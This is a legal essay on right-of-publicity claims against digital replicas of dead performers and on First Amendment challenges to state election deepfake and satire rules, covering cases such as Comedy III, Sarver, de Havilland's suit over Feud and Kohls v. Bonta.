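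These cases weaken the studio's defense of the thriller, because the replica acts, which is what the actor is famous for. Under the majority's approach in *Keller*, the new plot is like the outer-space concert hall, a new setting for the same person doing the same thing. Under Judge Thomas's approach, the studio would probably win, because a two-hour film contains much more than one person's face. The estate also has a procedural advantage. The Ninth Circuit treated transformation as a question of fact, so a studio can end the suit early only if no reasonable jury could find for the estate, and many producers would pay to avoid a trial.

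A few courts have given the celebrity's side even more weight. In 2003 Missouri's highest court let the hockey player Tony Twist sue over a comic book villain who shared his name. It reasoned that a product loses free speech protection if it predominantly exploits the commercial value of someone's identity, even if it is also expressive. A jury could easily find that a thriller marketed on a dead star's face does this. The Third Circuit refused to adopt the test in *Hart* because it would make judges act as art critics, deciding how much each element adds to a work.

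### The *Rogers* test

EA wanted the courts to use a different test, from a case about a film title. In *Ginger and Fred*, Federico Fellini told the story of two fictional dancers who had made a living imitating Ginger Rogers and Fred Astaire. Rogers sued. In *Rogers v. Grimaldi* (1989), a federal appeals court in New York rejected her right of publicity claim, because a film may use a celebrity's name in its title unless the title is wholly unrelated to the film or the film is a disguised advertisement for something else. On her trademark claim, the court held that a title is lawful if it has some artistic relevance to the work and does not explicitly mislead people about the work's source or content.

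This test favors the studio, because the replica is plainly relevant to a film in which it plays the lead, and the thriller does not advertise any other product. Under trademark law, the studio could not tell the public that the estate had approved the film or that the actor had really performed in it. A poster that credits him as the star without explanation would be legally risky.

The Third Circuit rejected the *Rogers* test for likeness claims because the test makes the right of publicity weakest where a person's fame is most valuable. Hart was a football player, so any football game would relate to him, and he could never protect his identity in that market. The same objection applies to actors and films. The Ninth Circuit also refused to use *Rogers* in *Keller*, but on the same day it used the test to reject a trademark claim by the retired football star Jim Brown over EA's *Madden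 NFL* games. Similar uses of a player's likeness led to opposite results, depending on which law the player sued under.

The Supreme Court has since narrowed *Rogers*. *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products* (2023) concerned "Bad Spaniels", a squeaky dog toy made to look like a whiskey bottle. The justices held unanimously that *Rogers* does not apply when a company uses someone else's trademark to brand its own goods, even as a joke. Courts must then ask the usual trademark question of whether consumers are likely to be confused. The Court did not decide whether *Rogers* is right in other situations, and three justices urged lower courts to handle it with care.

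This changes little for the thriller, because a film's characters do not normally indicate who made it. If the studio launched a line of thrillers under the dead actor's name, it would be using the name as a brand, and *Rogers* would no longer apply. *Jack Daniel's* also does not affect the estate's claim under state publicity law, because it is a decision about federal trademark law.

### Films about real lives

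Sergeant Jeffrey Sarver led a bomb disposal team in Iraq. Mark Boal, a journalist who had followed him there, wrote a magazine article about him and then the screenplay for *The Hurt Locker*, whose hero Sarver recognized as himself. In *Sarver v. Chartier* (2016), the Ninth Circuit rejected Sarver's right of publicity claim. It held that California's right of publicity, as Sarver wanted to apply it, was a content-based restriction on fully protected speech. It therefore applied strict scrutiny, and Sarver could not show a compelling interest. The court did not use the transformative test.

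The court still had to explain why Keller could sue and Sarver could not. It reasoned that Keller, like the human cannonball, had put years of work into a marketable performance, while Sarver was a private person who did his job and never sought attention, so the state had no reason to offer him an economic incentive to live the life he would have lived anyway. Rothman (2016), in *Ninth Circuit Tosses Hurt Locker Case*, thought the result plainly correct but this way of distinguishing the game cases unconvincing. The criticism is fair, because the distinction, taken literally, would give filmmakers more freedom to portray people who never sought publicity than to portray the famous.

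Two years later, a California appeals court considered a case brought by a famous person, Olivia de Havilland. The FX miniseries *Feud* (2017) dramatized the rivalry between her contemporaries Bette Davis and Joan Crawford. Catherine Zeta-Jones played de Havilland, who was still alive and had not agreed to it. The writers invented an interview for her and had her call her sister, Joan Fontaine, a "bitch". In a real 2016 interview for her 100th birthday, de Havilland had called Fontaine "Dragon Lady". De Havilland's expert valued the use of her identity, for about 16 minutes on screen, at between $1.38 million and $2.1 million.

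The trial judge let de Havilland's case against FX go ahead, concluding that her portrayal in *Feud* was not transformative because FX had admitted it wanted the portrayal to look as real as possible. EFF, a digital rights group that supported FX on appeal, warned that this reasoning would threaten dramas, documentaries and fan websites. The appeals court reversed the decision in March 2018. It held that the First Amendment protected *Feud* whether or not anyone had bought the right to portray de Havilland, and added that the series was transformative anyway. Her character took up about 4.2 percent of the series, and there was no evidence that viewers had watched because of her.

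*Realistic Docudramas Don't Violate California Publicity Rights* (Ochoa, 2018) describes the docudrama as a Hollywood staple, citing *Hidden Figures* and *Darkest Hour* among its examples. The ruling in the *Feud* lawsuit protects docudramas. But law professor Rebecca Tushnet's blog post on the ruling, *Feud lawsuit foiled, but questions about transformativeness remain* (2018), raises the question of whether sketch artists and game designers are equally free to depict real people without paying them. At present they are not. The Supreme Court has given games the same protection as books and films, so the medium alone cannot justify the difference.

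*Sarver* and the de Havilland case give the thriller's studio its best general argument, that films have full protection and the state must justify any restriction under strict scrutiny. The facts of those cases help the studio less, because the dead actor did build a marketable persona, appears in most of the thriller's scenes and is its main attraction, and because a living performer played the real person in both earlier works.

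### Why realism counts against a replica

Viewers could tell Zeta-Jones from de Havilland because she interpreted the role with her own face, voice and timing. Every film portrayal before digital replicas differed from the real person to some degree, and courts rarely had to say how much the difference mattered. A replica is meant to remove that difference so that the audience cannot tell it from the real person, which sounds very much like the "literal depiction" that lost Saderup his case.

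A good reply is that a replica copies the actor's face and voice, but other people create the performance. A writer supplies the lines, a director chooses the gestures, and often a human performer acts the part underneath the digital face. These choices are as creative as the ones FX made. *Comedy III* defines transformation as expression of something other than the likeness, and a detective story meets that definition.

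*Estate of Presley v. Russen* (1981), an old case about a stage act, points the other way. Elvis Presley's heirs sued an impersonator who performed a tribute called *The Big El Show*. The federal judge found that an imitation, however skilled, has no real creative component. He also found that the heirs would probably win, partly because the show took the activity that had made Presley famous. A replica that gave a Presley concert would be in the same position. The thriller's studio can at least argue that its actor never played this detective.

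Treating realism as a fault would, oddly, make a drama about the actor's own life more vulnerable as it became more accurate, while protecting a version that gave the actor a worm's head. Rothman (2018), in *First Amendment Protects Use of Olivia de Havilland in FEUD Docudrama*, stresses that the appeals court recognized the need to portray people realistically, in fiction as well as in biography. That suggests asking a narrower question, whether the new work competes with the performances the person sold. The court in *Comedy III* gave a version of this concern as the reason for its test, but it declined to make lost sales a separate factor because any successful use of a celebrity's image shows that a market for it existed. If competition is the question, the life story should be protected even if the replica is perfect. The thriller is a closer call because it offers audiences what the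 actor's own films offer.

### Performers and filmmakers

The Screen Actors Guild supported the owners of the Three Stooges' rights in *Comedy III*, and performers have asked for more control since. De Havilland (2018) made their case while FX's appeal was pending, in a letter to the Los Angeles Times titled *When studios portray real people, they should do so fairly and truthfully*. She argued that studios have a legal and moral responsibility to portray real lives with integrity and must not "steal the value of an actor's identity for profit".

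That argument is weak against *Feud* and much stronger against the thriller. Performers make their living with their faces and voices. A living actor can refuse a part because the script is bad or the politics are wrong, which a replica cannot do. If studios could use dead actors for free, they would also have less reason to hire living ones. Since the 2023 strike, the actors' union contract with the major studios has required consent for most digital replicas, but it does not bind hobbyists or companies outside the industry.

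Filmmakers answer that requiring consent would give people and their estates a veto. An estate could license an admiring biography and refuse an honest one, especially if the person had a lot to hide. The appeals court in the de Havilland case shared this concern and held that people portrayed in books, films and television have no right to control or veto the portrayal. De Havilland's witnesses had testified that producers customarily get permission. The court replied that producers often pay a small fee to avoid the cost of a baseless suit, and that the custom doesn't show the law requires permission.

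The veto argument works best for history and biography, where the story cannot be told about anyone else. It works less well for the thriller, because a consent rule for replicas leaves the studio free to film the same script with a living actor. The studio would mainly lose the dead man's drawing power, though the choice of a particular face can also carry meaning, as Warhol's did.

### Protection after death

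The families of dead performers have few other legal options, because American law generally does not allow a suit for defaming the dead. California's courts once gave them no publicity right either. In 1979 the state's highest court rejected a claim by Bela Lugosi's heirs over merchandise that showed him as Dracula, ruling that the right had died with him. The same year, four of its seven justices said the First Amendment would protect a fictional television film about the silent film star Rudolph Valentino even if the right had survived him.

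In 1984 the legislature gave heirs a right that lasted 50 years after death and now lasts 70. But the statute exempted plays, books, films, and radio and television programs, so for decades the estate in the thriller example would have had no claim under it.

California's Assembly Bill 1836, passed in 2024, ended that protection for digital replicas from January 2025. Anyone who makes, distributes or makes available a replica of a dead personality's voice or likeness in an expressive film or recording, without the rights holder's consent, owes $10,000 or the actual damages, whichever is greater. The estate does not have to prove deception. The thriller's producers would be liable. A biographical film that used a replica of the actor as himself could fall under an exception, and the NO FAKES Act in Congress has a similar clause for documentaries and biographies.

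New York recognized no right of publicity after death until section 50-f of its Civil Rights Law took effect in May 2021. The right lasts 40 years and covers only people who died after that date and lived in New York when they died. The section addresses replicas of dead performers who appear as fictional characters in scripted works, as in the thriller. As first enacted, it made the studio liable only if the public was likely to think that the estate had authorized the replica, and a conspicuous disclaimer in the credits and advertising was enough to avoid liability. In December 2025, Governor Hochul signed the synthetic performer law and an amendment to section 50-f that strengthened the requirement of heirs' consent, so a studio can no longer rely on the disclaimer.

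New York's original rule was easier to defend under the First Amendment than a consent rule, because it targeted a false impression and allowed the film once the studio had corrected that impression. A consent rule restricts even a thriller that discloses its replica at the start. If a court applied strict scrutiny, as the Ninth Circuit did in *Sarver*, the state would have to explain why a label is not enough. It could cite the human cannonball case and the interest in rewarding performers' work. That interest is weaker once the performer has died, although the court in *Comedy III* accepted that the prospect of leaving something to heirs might encourage creative work.

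### Dead public figures in Sora

On September 30, 2025, OpenAI released the video generator Sora 2 and a social app built on it. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* lists sharper realism and synchronized audio among the model's improvements. The app required a living person's permission before users could put that person in a video, but it let them depict historical figures. Within days it was full of synthetic clips of Martin Luther King Jr., Robin Williams, Michael Jackson and other dead celebrities, some affectionate and many crude. Williams's daughter Zelda and King's daughter Bernice publicly asked people to stop sending them videos of their fathers.

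On October 16, OpenAI and King's estate jointly announced that the company had paused depictions of King. OpenAI also said that representatives of other recently deceased public figures could ask it to keep those figures' likenesses out of Sora. The company acknowledged strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but said families should ultimately have control. Critics objected that this left each estate to discover the problem and complain.

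OpenAI gave the families more than the right of publicity probably would have. They objected to indignity, but *Comedy III* describes the right as an economic one that cannot stop disagreeable portrayals. King's estate has a strong precedent for merchandise, since Georgia's highest court ruled for it in 1982 against a company selling plastic busts of him. A user who posts a free clip mocking King is in a different position. The California Supreme Court even left open whether a fan who gives away T-shirts of a dead musician would be liable. California's 2024 law might cover a clip that simply has King deliver a speech he never gave, but it exempts satire and parody.

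No court ruled on any of this before OpenAI withdrew Sora, which became unavailable on April 26, 2026, according to a notice on the company's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). OpenAI seems to have withdrawn it because of cost, not likeness rights. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* describes the decision as part of a wider cut to side projects that used too much server capacity, and its headline suggests that the company may bring Sora back.

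A music case may produce a ruling sooner. In early November 2026, Elvis Presley's estate and the owners of rights in his music sued the music generator Suno in California, alleging copyright infringement and unlawful use of his name, image and likeness (Henderson, 2026, *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*). The estate also asked a court to stop an imitation 45 years earlier, in the case over *The Big El Show*.

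## Why have courts blocked laws on political deepfakes?

Most election deepfake laws that courts have ruled on have failed because they restrict false political speech without requiring proof that it harmed anyone. Since 2024, federal judges have ruled against laws in California, Hawaii and Montana. To defend such a law, a state has to show an effect on voters and explain why a narrower law could not protect them. An effect on voters is much harder to prove than harm to a dead actor's estate, which can point to a performance and a licensing fee.

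### What California's AB 2839 prohibits

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, a commentator who posts as "Mr. Reagan", published a mock presidential campaign ad for Vice President Kamala Harris. In it, a synthetic version of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labeled the video a parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without saying it was one. Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video and on September 17 signed Assembly Bill 2839. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him. The Babylon Bee, a conservative satire site, and Kelly Chang Rickert, who also posts political humor, later joined the case.

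To violate AB 2839, a person must do all of the following:

- distribute "materially deceptive" content, meaning audio or video that someone has digitally created or altered so that a reasonable person would take it for an authentic record
- depict one of the subjects the statute lists, such as a candidate doing or saying something that never happened, an elections official, a voting machine or a ballot
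- do so in a way that is reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects or, for the other subjects, to falsely undermine confidence in an election's outcome
- act with malice, which here means knowing that the content is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is

The California law applies for 120 days before an election and, in special cases, for 60 days afterward, according to JURIST's *Federal court blocks California law regulating deepfakes ahead of election* (2024).

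Its malice requirement was close to the actual malice rule from *New York Times v. Sullivan*, so the law did not punish honest mistakes. Its enforcement provisions were much looser, allowing anyone who received the content to sue for damages, attorney's fees and a court order, even against someone who had only reposted it. Satirists, broadcasters and candidates who made deepfakes of themselves could avoid the ban by adding a disclaimer.

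### The reasoning in *Kohls v. Bonta*

Judge John Mendez blocked the law temporarily in October 2024 and permanently on August 29, 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025).

Mendez first found that AB 2839 is content-based, because it applies only to certain topics and treats false depictions differently from true ones. California agreed that strict scrutiny applied to the ban.

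He also found that the statute discriminates by viewpoint, since it could cover a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe but not one of the same candidate rescuing a child. This is the most debatable part of the ruling, because defamation law does not cover flattering falsehoods either, and courts do not treat that as viewpoint discrimination. The finding is more convincing for the clause on confidence in elections. That clause bans fakes that make a vote count look crooked but not fakes that make it look clean, so the state favors speech that supports its own institutions.

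The law also discriminated among speakers. A broadcaster could air a deepfake with a disclaimer, but an ordinary citizen could not make a non-satirical one lawful by adding a label. Broadcasters and websites were exempt from damages.

California argued that AB 2839 mostly covers defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment does not protect. Mendez found that the statute went well beyond both. It required only a reasonable likelihood of harm, and it counted harm to "electoral prospects", which defamation law does not recognize. Unlike fraud, it did not require reliance or injury. The state argued that an intent to manipulate voters was sufficient harm, but Mendez replied that the Supreme Court had protected a knowing lie in *United States v. Alvarez*, the Stolen Valor case.

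Mendez thought the biggest difference between AB 2839 and defamation law was who could sue. Normally, only the person defamed can sue for defamation. Under AB 2839, any Harris supporter who came across the parody could have sued Kohls and the people who shared it. Mendez wrote that the law let almost anyone act as a "censorship czar".

He did accept that the state had a compelling interest. The legislature had cited robocalls before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, in which a fake Joe Biden urged people not to vote. California's expert witness reported that political deepfakes can confuse voters, keep some of them from voting and weaken their trust in results.

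The law failed because California did not prove that less restrictive methods would be ineffective. Showing that a ban was easier was not enough. Mendez pointed to existing claims for defamation, invasion of privacy and copyright infringement, and the plaintiffs proposed fact-checking and public education. California's expert said that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too quickly for governments to counter. The plaintiffs' expert said that Community Notes, the system on X that lets users attach corrections to posts, and the chatbot Grok were already in use and could work at scale. This is better evidence that people use the tools than that corrections reach voters in time, but California had the burden of proof, and Mendez found no substantial evidence that the alternatives would fail.

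The state also asked Judge Mendez to follow *Moody v. NetChoice* and weigh the law's valid applications against its invalid ones. He held that this weighing could not save a law that discriminates by topic or viewpoint, because the defect is present in every application. Challengers who can show such discrimination may therefore avoid much of the slow record-building that *Moody* otherwise requires.

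His last main objection was that the law was vague. A fake clip of a candidate promising open borders might please the candidate's supporters and anger everyone else, so nobody can say in advance whether it is "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's prospects. At oral argument, the state's lawyer took no position on whether AB 2839 covered the Harris video itself. If the state could not say whether the law covered the video that started the lawsuit, other speakers had little chance of knowing whether it covered theirs.

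### What the ruling leaves in place

The injunction protects only Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Rickert from California's enforcement of AB 2839. The state had asked in 2024 for any relief to be narrow, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court had limited judges' power to protect people who are not parties to a case. In principle, California could still use the law against someone else. Mendez's reasoning would give that person a strong defense, although other courts do not have to follow one trial judge's decision.

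California appealed on September 19, 2025, and both sides had filed their main briefs by March 11, 2026. In August 2026 the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute listed no decision from the Ninth Circuit. Its summary of the plaintiffs' brief discusses only AB 2655, a companion law on platforms' removal of deepfakes, which Mendez struck down in early August 2025. A ruling may therefore have less bearing on AB 2839 than the name of the case suggests.

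The other three laws that challengers have taken to court differ from California's in ways that help to show which features matter.

| State | When the law applies | Does it cover flattering deepfakes? | Status after the latest ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 120 days before an election, and in special cases 60 days after | No | Permanently blocked for three plaintiffs |
| Hawaii | February to November of even-numbered years | Yes, if they might change votes | Permanently blocked |
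| Montana | 60 days before an election | Unclear | Provisionally blocked for two plaintiffs |
| Minnesota | 90 days before an election or party nominating convention, and during absentee voting | Yes, if meant to influence the result | In force |

### Hawaii

Courts blocked Hawaii's Act 191, passed in 2024, even though it avoided two of the problems with AB 2839. It covered any deceptive media distributed with reckless disregard of the risk that it would change how people vote, including media that helped a candidate. It also let any speaker escape liability by adding a disclaimer.

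The Babylon Bee sued in June 2025 with Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident who wanted to post AI images of Governor Josh Green. One would have shown him holding a sign reading "Satire and parody require labels". The state argued that neither plaintiff had anything to fear because the law did not cover satire. But the statute had no satire exemption, and the state's officials never promised not to enforce it against the plaintiffs.

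The judge ruled for both plaintiffs on January 30, 2026 (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She found that the law's text did not discriminate by viewpoint, but she expected that it would in practice, because no candidate will sue over a deepfake that wins them votes. The law still faced strict scrutiny because it discriminated by content and speaker. As in California, the state proved a compelling interest, even though nothing showed that legislators had looked at any example of a deepfake affecting an election.

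The state's own expert weakened its case that the law was narrowly tailored. He agreed that people with better media literacy and more political knowledge are more likely to spot political deepfakes and less likely to believe them. His only reservation was that teaching those skills would cost more than a ban. The judge replied, quoting the Supreme Court, that a state may not "sacrifice speech for efficiency". Hawaii's lawyers had also argued that Act 191 was mostly valid because much of what it restricted was already unprotected defamation, but this suggested that the state could have relied on defamation law. An election fraud statute already prohibited knowingly publishing false information about when, where and how to vote, and the state offered no evidence that these older laws were inadequate.

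The breadth of Act 191 added to its constitutional problems. It applied to anything made with "digital technology", a term it did not define, and the state's lawyers conceded that it could cover a private message seen by one person. A first offense was a petty misdemeanor, but it was a felony if the offender intended to cause violence. Organizations representing voters likely to be deceived could also sue. The injunction came three days before the law was due to take effect for the 2026 campaign. It bars the state defendants from enforcing Act 191 and does not limit that protection to the Babylon Bee and O'Brien.

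### Montana

Montana's law is the closest of the four to a simple labeling rule. It requires disclaimers on negative political ads with AI-generated content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). It covers anyone who knew or should have known that an election communication was a deepfake, a weaker knowledge requirement than California's.

Accountability in State Government, a political committee run by former Republican state legislator Dan Bartel, mailed voters doctored pictures of three candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun badges. The candidates complained to Montana's election regulator, Commissioner of Political Practices Christopher Gallus. On August 20, 2026, the day before a federal hearing on the state's deepfake law, Gallus dismissed the complaints because he found the mailers "humorous or outlandish" enough to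 fall under the law's satire exemption (Ibrahim, 2026, *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock*).

The case continued, and on September 16 Judge Susan Watters ruled that Bartel and his committee were likely to win. According to Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, she accepted that they still had good reason to fear enforcement, given the complaints and the regulator's actions during the primary. Her provisional order protects only Bartel and the committee.

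Montana's law raises a constitutional problem partly because it refers to an "intent to injure the reputation" of a candidate or party. A committee that gives its own candidate a fake crowd of admirers has no such intent, so the label requirement falls mainly on criticism. The statute also refers to an intent to otherwise deceive a voter, which might cover the fake crowd, and a court could possibly read the law as more even-handed for that reason. KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026) reported that the law's sponsor defended it as a disclosure rule that prohibits no advertisement. But a label can also burden a speaker, especially one whose message depends on an exaggerated picture.

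### Minnesota

Minnesota has the harshest of these laws, and it remains in force. Since 2023, the state has made it a crime to share a realistic deepfake of someone without their consent shortly before an election, if the sharer intends to injure a candidate or influence the result. The law applies even if the sharer did not know it was a deepfake, as long as they reasonably should have. Under a 2024 amendment, state or local candidates who break the law forfeit their nomination or office and are barred from future appointments.

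Kohls also sued there, with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had reshared Musk's post of the Harris video. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, ruled against both on February 9, 2026, without deciding whether the law is constitutional. Colloton (2026) explained for the court that the law covers only deepfakes realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe. Kohls labels his videos as parody, so the law does not cover them and he has no standing to challenge it. He argued that the law would discourage other people from sharing his work, but he had no evidence of that, and X users had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times.

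Franson did have standing, because she had shared the video without a label. She lost because she waited 16 months to ask for a preliminary injunction, which is meant to be an urgent request. She had also voted for the 2023 law. The judges left the trial court free to consider a permanent injunction later, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog. In March, Kohls and Franson asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*.

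The result does not support the law. Minnesota's statute limits who can sue more than California's does, and its definition excludes videos that nobody would believe. But it applies even if a deepfake harms no one and changes no votes. In 2014, the Eighth Circuit struck down a Minnesota law against false statements about ballot questions, even though that law required the speaker to know the statement was false or to act recklessly. A deepfake law with a weaker knowledge requirement would have to overcome that precedent.

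The rulings so far bind few other states. *Political Media*, WashU Law's table of state statutes, also lists deepfake or disclosure laws in Kentucky, Michigan, Mississippi, Nevada and New Hampshire.

### The case for the states

A convincing deepfake differs from an ordinary campaign lie because it looks like evidence. If a rival accuses a senator of taking a bribe, voters can ask for proof, but a fake video of the bribe seems to be that proof. If the video appears on the Sunday before an election, corrections have almost no time to spread. A defamation suit can take years, and winning damages would not change the election result.

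The states had expert evidence for parts of this argument. Hawaii's witnesses cited research that deepfakes can reduce trust in news on social media, create uncertainty that affects whether people vote, and lead people to dismiss genuine recordings. Defamation law does little to address that last harm, because the person who benefits may be a politician caught on a real recording.

The evidence showed that deepfakes can mislead people, but there was much less evidence on whether a ban or a label would reduce the harm. It also did not clearly distinguish deepfakes from other lies. The plaintiffs' expert in Hawaii replied that written misinformation also convinces people and spreads quickly. If he is right, the state has little reason to single out synthetic media.

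The Hawaii judge chose between the experts without a trial. Both sides had told her that no important facts were in dispute, although their witnesses disagreed about whether corrections work. A state defending a similar law would do better to ask for a trial and present studies of what happens when fact-checkers respond to a deepfake released in the last days of a campaign.

In a brief supporting California, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) offered a different defense, comparing AB 2839 with laws against impersonating government officials and laws against misappropriating a person's likeness. Both comparisons are persuasive. In *Alvarez*, Justice Kennedy distinguished impersonation laws because they protect the integrity of government, and a fake recording of an elections official announcing that a count was fraudulent comes close to impersonation. Misappropriation law supports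 treating a deepfake as a wrong to the person whose face and voice it uses, even if it changes no votes.

EPIC's comparison of AB 2839 to older laws also showed the new law's weakness because, as Mendez noted, EPIC conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly." Misappropriation law mainly concerns trade. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny when Sergeant Sarver tried to use misappropriation law against *The Hurt Locker*, and a campaign video has at least as much protection as a film.

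California also argued that its disclaimers resembled the notices that tell voters who paid for an advertisement. Courts review such notices under "exacting scrutiny", which requires a substantial connection to an important government interest but is easier to satisfy than strict scrutiny. Mendez rejected the comparison because the state was making humorists change a creative work. The argument would be stronger for a campaign committee's paid television ad than for a YouTube comedy, but AB 2839 did not distinguish between them.

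### What a surviving law might look like

Mendez suggested that California limit its law to demonstrably false factual statements, such as those about the time, date, place or manner of voting. A false closing time for the polls is easy to check, and nobody has to guess whether it helps or hurts a candidate. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), a case about political clothing at polling places, the Supreme Court said in a footnote that it did not doubt states could prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures.

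A statute that covered only false voting times and places would miss the New Hampshire robocalls, in which a fake Biden told Democrats to save their votes for November, implying that they would lose something later by voting in the primary. The statute should also cover false claims about the consequences of voting. Violations can be hard to prove, too. In 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. The Federal Communications Commission had already fined him $6 million under rules against disguising the source of a call, which apply regardless of what the caller says.

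Even a law against false statements about voting rules can restrict too much speech. On August 20, 2026, the Eighth Circuit sided with the Minnesota Voters Alliance, a group that wants to say that certain felons cannot vote. Minnesota law lets felons vote once they are out of prison, but the group believes that the state constitution requires more. A lower court had thought that Minnesota could probably punish the group for saying so, but the appeals court disagreed (Stras, 2026). A statement about who is eligible to vote can be a legal opinion, unlike a statement about when polls close. A careful statute would cover only facts that officials have settled, and would apply only to people who knew the statement was false and intended to keep others from voting.

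Such a law would not need to mention AI. A text message with a false election date does the same damage as a deepfake of a governor announcing one, and a rule covering both would be easier to defend than one limited to deepfakes. Hawaii's older election fraud statute already works this way.

But a law on voting procedures would not cover the deepfakes that worry candidates most, such as a fabricated racist remark released the night before the vote. Mendez suggested that only candidates be allowed to sue over those, and only if unprotected false speech had actually harmed them. Such a law would resemble defamation law with a few additions. A legislature could require proof of actual malice and that reasonable viewers took the video as real, then give these suits priority in court. Stopping a video quickly would be the hardest part, because American courts are very reluctant to block publication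 before a full hearing on whether the speech is protected.

A labeling rule might also survive if it covered only paid advertisements by candidates and committees, treated flattering and hostile deepfakes alike, and required a notice no more intrusive than the line that names the sponsor. The laws in California, Hawaii and Montana each lacked at least one of these features. No federal appeals court appears to have ruled on the merits of an election deepfake law, so even a well-drafted rule would have little precedent to support it.

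## Does satire keep its protection when viewers take it for real?

A deepfake law that exempts satire needs a way to recognize it. The leading precedent, the US Supreme Court's *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), strongly protects satire about public figures, but the parody in that case was not believable.

Hustler, a pornographic magazine, printed a mock advertisement for Campari inside the front cover of its November 1983 issue. In Campari's real advertisements, celebrities gave interviews about their "first time", which turned out to mean their first taste of the drink. Hustler's version paired the name and picture of Jerry Falwell, a nationally known minister, with an invented interview in which he described drunken sex with his mother in an outhouse. Small print at the bottom read "ad parody - not to be taken seriously", and the table of contents listed the page as fiction.

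The jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because readers could not reasonably have understood the page as describing actual events, but it still awarded him $200,000 for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The Supreme Court threw out the award without a dissent. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that a public figure cannot collect damages for distress over such a parody unless it contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice. Falwell had argued that the page was too outrageous to deserve protection, but Rehnquist answered that an "outrageousness" test would let jurors punish speech they disliked. Hustler's wish to hurt Falwell did not remove the protection either, since political cartoonists often want to hurt their subjects, as Thomas Nast did when he attacked William "Boss" Tweed, the corrupt New York politician.

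This result depended on the jury's finding that nobody would have believed the parody, which meant it contained no false statement of fact for Falwell to sue over. Rehnquist was much harder on factual falsehoods, which he called "particularly valueless", and he said the damage they do is hard to repair by answering them. If Hustler had released a realistic replica of Falwell making a plausible confession to a hidden camera, a jury might well have found for him on libel. Viewers can tell that a realistic replica is a joke only from its content, label or surroundings.

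### The Harris parody

The mock campaign ad by Christopher Kohls had all three kinds of clue when he posted it on July 26, 2024. He titled it "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY", his channel specialized in videos of politicians mocking their own candidacies, and the synthetic Harris said she had spent four years under "the ultimate deep state puppet". According to the *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2024), Kohls had about 80,000 followers on X, while Elon Musk's repost drew more than 100 million views. Most of the audience therefore probably saw the video without its title and had to judge it by its words and a convincing voice.

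When California defended AB 2839, its law on election deepfakes, in 2024, it argued that a voter who came across the video could have thought it was real. By 2025 the state was arguing that the law did not cover the plaintiffs' videos at all, because parody does not purport to be an authentic record. Judge John Mendez disagreed, noting that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' parodies of Harris, Governor Newsom and Senator Elizabeth Warren for real videos.

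Mendez also read the statute more broadly than this evidence required. He thought a video could violate the law if it appeared authentic "in some respect", even if it misled nobody. But the definition in AB 2839 depended on what a reasonable person would take for an authentic record. The Eighth Circuit later read Minnesota's similar law to exclude parody that its maker had labeled.

California's exemption let satirists publish realistic deepfakes if they added a notice that the material "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". The notice had to stay on screen for the whole video, in letters at least as large as any other text, and would have filled the frame of Kohls's video. Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California concluded that the exemption gave "no refuge at all". A mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke", but a satirist who could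 not be sure how viewers would react would add it to avoid a lawsuit.

The state suggested dropping the size rule and keeping the notice. Mendez refused because, with the ban gone, the remaining rule would have required labels on jokes but not on serious fakes meant to deceive. In 2024 he had been more open to labels, writing that a narrow enough labeling rule might survive. The one rule he left in force that year required audio recordings to include a spoken disclosure at the beginning, at the end and every two minutes. In 2025 he struck that rule down too because it applied only to candidates who made recordings of themselves.

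### Intent or a reasonable viewer

A legislature can define satire by what the speaker meant or by what a reasonable viewer would understand.

Under an intent standard, a deadpan clip is lawful if its maker meant it as mockery, however many people believed it. This suits satire, since much of it works by briefly fooling the audience. The Onion, a satirical newspaper, made that argument to the Supreme Court in 2022 in support of Anthony Novak, an Ohio man whom police had arrested for running a Facebook page that imitated theirs. But intent is hard to prove. Someone who fabricates a candidate's confession can call it satire once reporters expose it, and a jury would then have to decide what the maker intended. Some makers also intend both to amuse their own side and to mislead the other.

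A reasonable-viewer standard, based on how an ordinary person who pays attention to context would understand the work, avoids most of that guesswork, and courts already use it in defamation cases. An appeals court that heard an earlier stage of Novak's case remarked that the law does not use a "most gullible person on Facebook" standard. In *Farah v. Esquire Magazine* (2013), *Esquire*'s politics blog had published an invented story that a publisher was recalling and pulping its book questioning President Obama's birthplace. Enough people believed the story that *Esquire* added a clarification the same day. An appeals court still ruled for the magazine because a reasonable reader would have noticed the story's absurd details and the blog's habit of publishing satire.

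A deadpan video on the Babylon Bee's own channel would probably be safe under either a reasonable-viewer test or an intent standard. If an anonymous account posted the same video with a plausible script and no clues that it was satire, it would fail the reasonable-viewer test, but its maker could still win under an intent standard by proving a comic purpose.

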